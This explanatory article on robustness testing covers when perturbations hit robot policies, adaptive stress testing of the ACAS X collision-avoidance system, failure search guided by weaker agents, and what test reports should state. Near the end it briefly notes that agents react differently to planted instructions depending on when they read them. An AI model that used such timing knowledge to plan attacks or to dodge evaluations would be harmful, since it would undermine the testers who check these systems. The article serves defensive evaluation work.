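Pakdamansavoji found that changes in what the robot sees, such as noise, lighting or a shifted camera, reduced performance by 5.4 points less when they began mid-motion than when they were present from the start. The estimated difference was in the same direction for all ten policies.

This is probably because a robot partway through a movement has less left to do with a bad view. To check this, Pakdamansavoji returned the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction but left the view changed. Every policy then scored 3.0 to 20.4 points lower than in the mid-motion run, partly because the rewound robot had fewer steps left in which to finish.

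X-VLA benefited for a different reason. It plans 30 actions at a time and carries out 20 before it processes a new image, so it kept following a plan made from a clean image. Acting on old readings was the weakness in the simulated chemical plant, but here following an old plan was better than making a new one from a corrupted image.

The timing of physical changes, such as moving the target or pushing the arm, had no detectable effect. The estimate was a loss of 0.6 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 2.2 to a gain of 0.9. Replacing the instruction mid-motion seemed to be 9.4 points worse than giving the new one at the start, but this result came from a smaller exploratory test.

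### Why the average does not settle the adversarial case

These results concern changes made at an ordinary moment. By default, the change came when the gripper was first within 6 centimetres of the object, typically about halfway through the instruction. Pakdamansavoji deliberately never used the outcome to choose the moment. That is the right way to measure the effect of timing in general, but an attacker would choose the moment for the outcome it produces.

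Suppose a robot normally succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and a certain change makes no difference at 99 of 100 possible moments but always causes failure at the other one. An attacker who knows that moment can reduce the success rate to zero. Making the change at a random moment lowers the rate by only 0.7 points on average, which a test with a few hundred runs would probably not detect.

An exploratory test suggests that timing matters. Noise in the camera image began at different stages of an instruction and continued to the end. For tasks with blocks, the success rates of three policies changed as follows, in percentage points.

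| Noise begins | FLOWER | MoDE | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the instruction | −6.8 | −22.7 | −25.0 |
| During the approach | +3.1 | 0.0 | −3.1 |
| Just before the grasp | −6.7 | −11.1 | −8.9 |
| At contact | −2.4 | −2.4 | −4.8 |
| While carrying the block | 0.0 | +1.0 | −2.0 |

Noise that began just before the grasp did more harm than noise that began during the approach and lasted longer. If only the length of exposure mattered, the loss should shrink steadily from top to bottom. This could be a critical window, but chance could also explain it, because there were at most 100 cases per stage and the mix of tasks differed.

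Unlike a transient attack, the main changes also stay in place. A change that arrives late has less time to do harm, so it does less damage even if the system is equally vulnerable at that point. In another exploratory test, a block moved and then returned after ten steps. FLOWER lost nothing on average, MoDE lost 8.9 points and X-VLA lost 11.6, but with only 43 to 48 cases each, these numbers are very uncertain.

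Nobody designed the noise or lighting in these tests to mislead a particular policy. Wu and colleagues' random patch did far less harm than an optimised one shown for the same length of time. A robot that copes with ordinary noise mid-motion may therefore still be vulnerable to a calculated perturbation at the same moment.

### Searching for the worst case

Instead of waiting for a random test to hit a decisive moment, a tester can have a program look for one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, turned this search into a game against the system. At each step, a reinforcement learning agent chooses a disturbance, such as a turn by another aircraft. It looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure:

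maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T), subject to the run ending in failure.

Here xₜ is the disturbance at step t, sₜ is the state of the simulation, T is the last step at which the agent chooses a disturbance, and p is the probability of that disturbance according to a model of normal behaviour.

The agent receives a reward for causing a failure. If the run ends safely, its penalty is the smallest distance between the aircraft, so a near miss scores better than a wide one, which guides the search before it has found any failure. At every step, the agent also receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so likelier sequences of disturbances score higher. For example, a route to a collision that needs two disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 10, has a combined probability of 1 in 100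 and scores higher than a route that needs a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

Lee and colleagues used a program that learns to search for failures in a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. ACAS X itself does not learn and chooses its advice from tables calculated in advance. Each encounter lasted up to 50 steps of one second. A near-collision meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, while random sampling with the same computing time found none.

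Several of these near-collisions depended on precise timing. The simulated pilots took five seconds to follow a first instruction and three seconds to follow a later one. In one encounter, ACAS X told the upper aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before its pilot responded. The pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft from below. ACAS X reversed its instruction, but the second delay left too little time. The advice suited the aircraft's positions when ACAS X gave it, but no longer did when the pilot followed it. Similarly, an AI agent might decide to buy a ticket at one price and complete the purchase after the price has changed.

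This kind of search has since spread to other systems. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) found more failures, and more likely ones, than their baseline methods did. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) applies a neural-network version of the search to autonomous systems. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) develops an approach in which experts help by naming dangerous situations.

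### Learning from weaker agents

A tester searching for failures needs some sign of getting closer to one. The distance between two aircraft is such a sign, but many tasks give only a final result of success or failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem with a simulated humanoid trained to stand, which fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the 300,000 episodes used to train the humanoid.

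The solution uses earlier versions of the same agent, which fall more often. A neural network learns from those versions to predict the probability of failure from a given starting position. The tester then draws many starting positions, runs the final agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. For the humanoid, the median search took 33 episodes, and this method needed about 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing. For an agent in the driving game TORCS, it took 5 episodes, about 198 times fewer.

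The same predictions can help estimate how often the agent fails in normal use, even though the tests favour dangerous starting positions. If the tester picks a position 100 times as often as it would normally occur, each failure from that position counts as one hundredth of a failure. Poor predictions make the corrected estimate less precise, but it is still right on average as long as the tester never excludes a position that could lead to failure.

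The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. If training removes all the old weaknesses and creates a new one, the predictions may direct testers to the wrong conditions. Uesato and colleagues searched over starting conditions, such as the robot's posture or the shape of the track, but not over the timing of a perturbation. In principle, a tester could treat that timing as one more condition and learn which times are risky.

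Newer tools for robots apply a similar idea to scenes. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) argue that random tests can understate the risk because failures are rare and occur in clusters. Their method learns from earlier runs which scenes are risky, while still trying varied ones. It found up to 29.7 per cent more failures than the methods they compared it with. *VLAMotor* (2026) reports that another tool found failures in 1,108 of 1,200 generated tests (92 per cent) on three robot policies. Because the tool selects difficult tests, this rate does not show how often the robots fail in ordinary use.

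These tools mainly show where a robot fails. A tester who wants to know when it fails would have to include timing in the search, as attackers of game-playing agents do when they choose which time steps to attack.

### What a search costs

Even a guided search can take many simulations. Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 for each encounter between two aircraft, or 200,000 for the 100 encounters. An exhaustive search over time would take even more. Trying a change at each of the 360 possible steps in all 1,526 cases that Pakdamansavoji used would take about 550,000 runs for each policy and each kind of change. The actual experiment needed roughly two runs per case, plus the undisturbed runs.

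The tester must also be able to repeat a run exactly up to the chosen moment. In the CALVIN simulator, restoring a saved state could shift objects by up to a centimetre, so each run had to replay every action from the beginning. With this replay, 283 of the 293 control runs in which the tester changed nothing matched the original exactly, and 290 had the same outcomes. A physical robot cannot repeat a run this precisely, and a tester cannot rewind a live website or market.

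Interrupting a task can also create false failures. In an early version of the test, pushing the arm while it carried a block appeared to reduce success by 63 points. The simulator determines success by comparing the scene with how it looked at the start of the instruction, and the push had upset that comparison. When Pakdamansavoji corrected the reference, the drop disappeared.

Picking the worst result from many moments also exaggerates how vulnerable the system is at that moment. Suppose a policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time no matter when it is perturbed, and a tester tries 100 moments five times each. There is a 49 per cent chance that at least one moment will show no more than one success in five. The tester should therefore repeat the perturbation at that moment in new runs before reporting a critical window.

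### Whether the worst case is realistic

A search can almost always find some way to make a system fail. For example, another car can swerve into the lane too late for any driver to avoid a crash. For this reason, Lee and colleagues look for the most likely failure, but they still judged many of their near-collisions to be operationally very rare. In some, the pilot first flew in the opposite direction to the advice, and in others, an aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass. Real pilots are even less likely to do this than the model implied, because they receive an earlier warning that the simulation left out.

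Fixing a rare failure can also make the system worse in common situations. ACAS X could guard against sudden manoeuvres by intervening earlier, but it would then give more unnecessary alerts. Its designers have to weigh the added protection against the extra alerts, which requires knowing how likely each situation is.

This objection is weaker when the failure comes from an attack. The probability that random noise would produce a certain false image at a given moment is no guide to how often an attacker will produce it on purpose. It is more useful to ask whether an attacker could do so with the access, time and information available. For example, a stop sign would very rarely appear for half a second in an advertisement by accident, but someone who controls the screen could easily put one there.

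The search should have the same limits as the attacker. If it uses the system's internal state but the attacker can only watch from outside, it may find moments the attacker could never recognise. Shen and colleagues' satellite attack, for example, succeeded less often when they could not tune its settings to the recording under attack. A test with full access gives a useful upper limit on the danger, and a second test with only the attacker's information shows how much of that danger is practical.

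### What a test report should state about time

If a report states only that a robot's success rate fell from 80 to 79 per cent when testers perturbed its camera, a reader cannot tell whether the robot has a critical window. The table shows what else the report would need, using an invented robot that takes 1,000 steps in 50 seconds.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Length of each perturbation | One step, or 0.05 seconds |
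| Whether the change stayed or ended | Clean images returned at the next step |
| How testers chose the moment | 600 random steps, then a guided search |
| What the search could observe | The camera images, but not the robot's internal state |
| Cost of the search | 20,000 simulated runs |
| Average result | Success fell from 80 to 79 per cent |
| Result at the worst moment | Success fell to 15 per cent at step 412, in 200 new runs |
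| How long testers watched afterwards | To the end of the next task |

The same information matters for software agents, whose response to a planted instruction can depend on whether they read it early or late. For these agents, the report should also give the time in seconds, because a count of actions leaves out the time between them, such as ten seconds spent planning.

Testers who find no failures should report how brief a vulnerability their tests could have missed. If 600 random single-step perturbations cause no failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.5 per cent of the steps are decisive. In a task of 1,000 steps, as many as four could still be decisive. Ruling out even one decisive step with the same confidence would take about 3,000 random tests, or one test at each of the 1,000 steps if the perturbation always works at a decisive step. Either result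 would apply only to the kind of perturbation tested.
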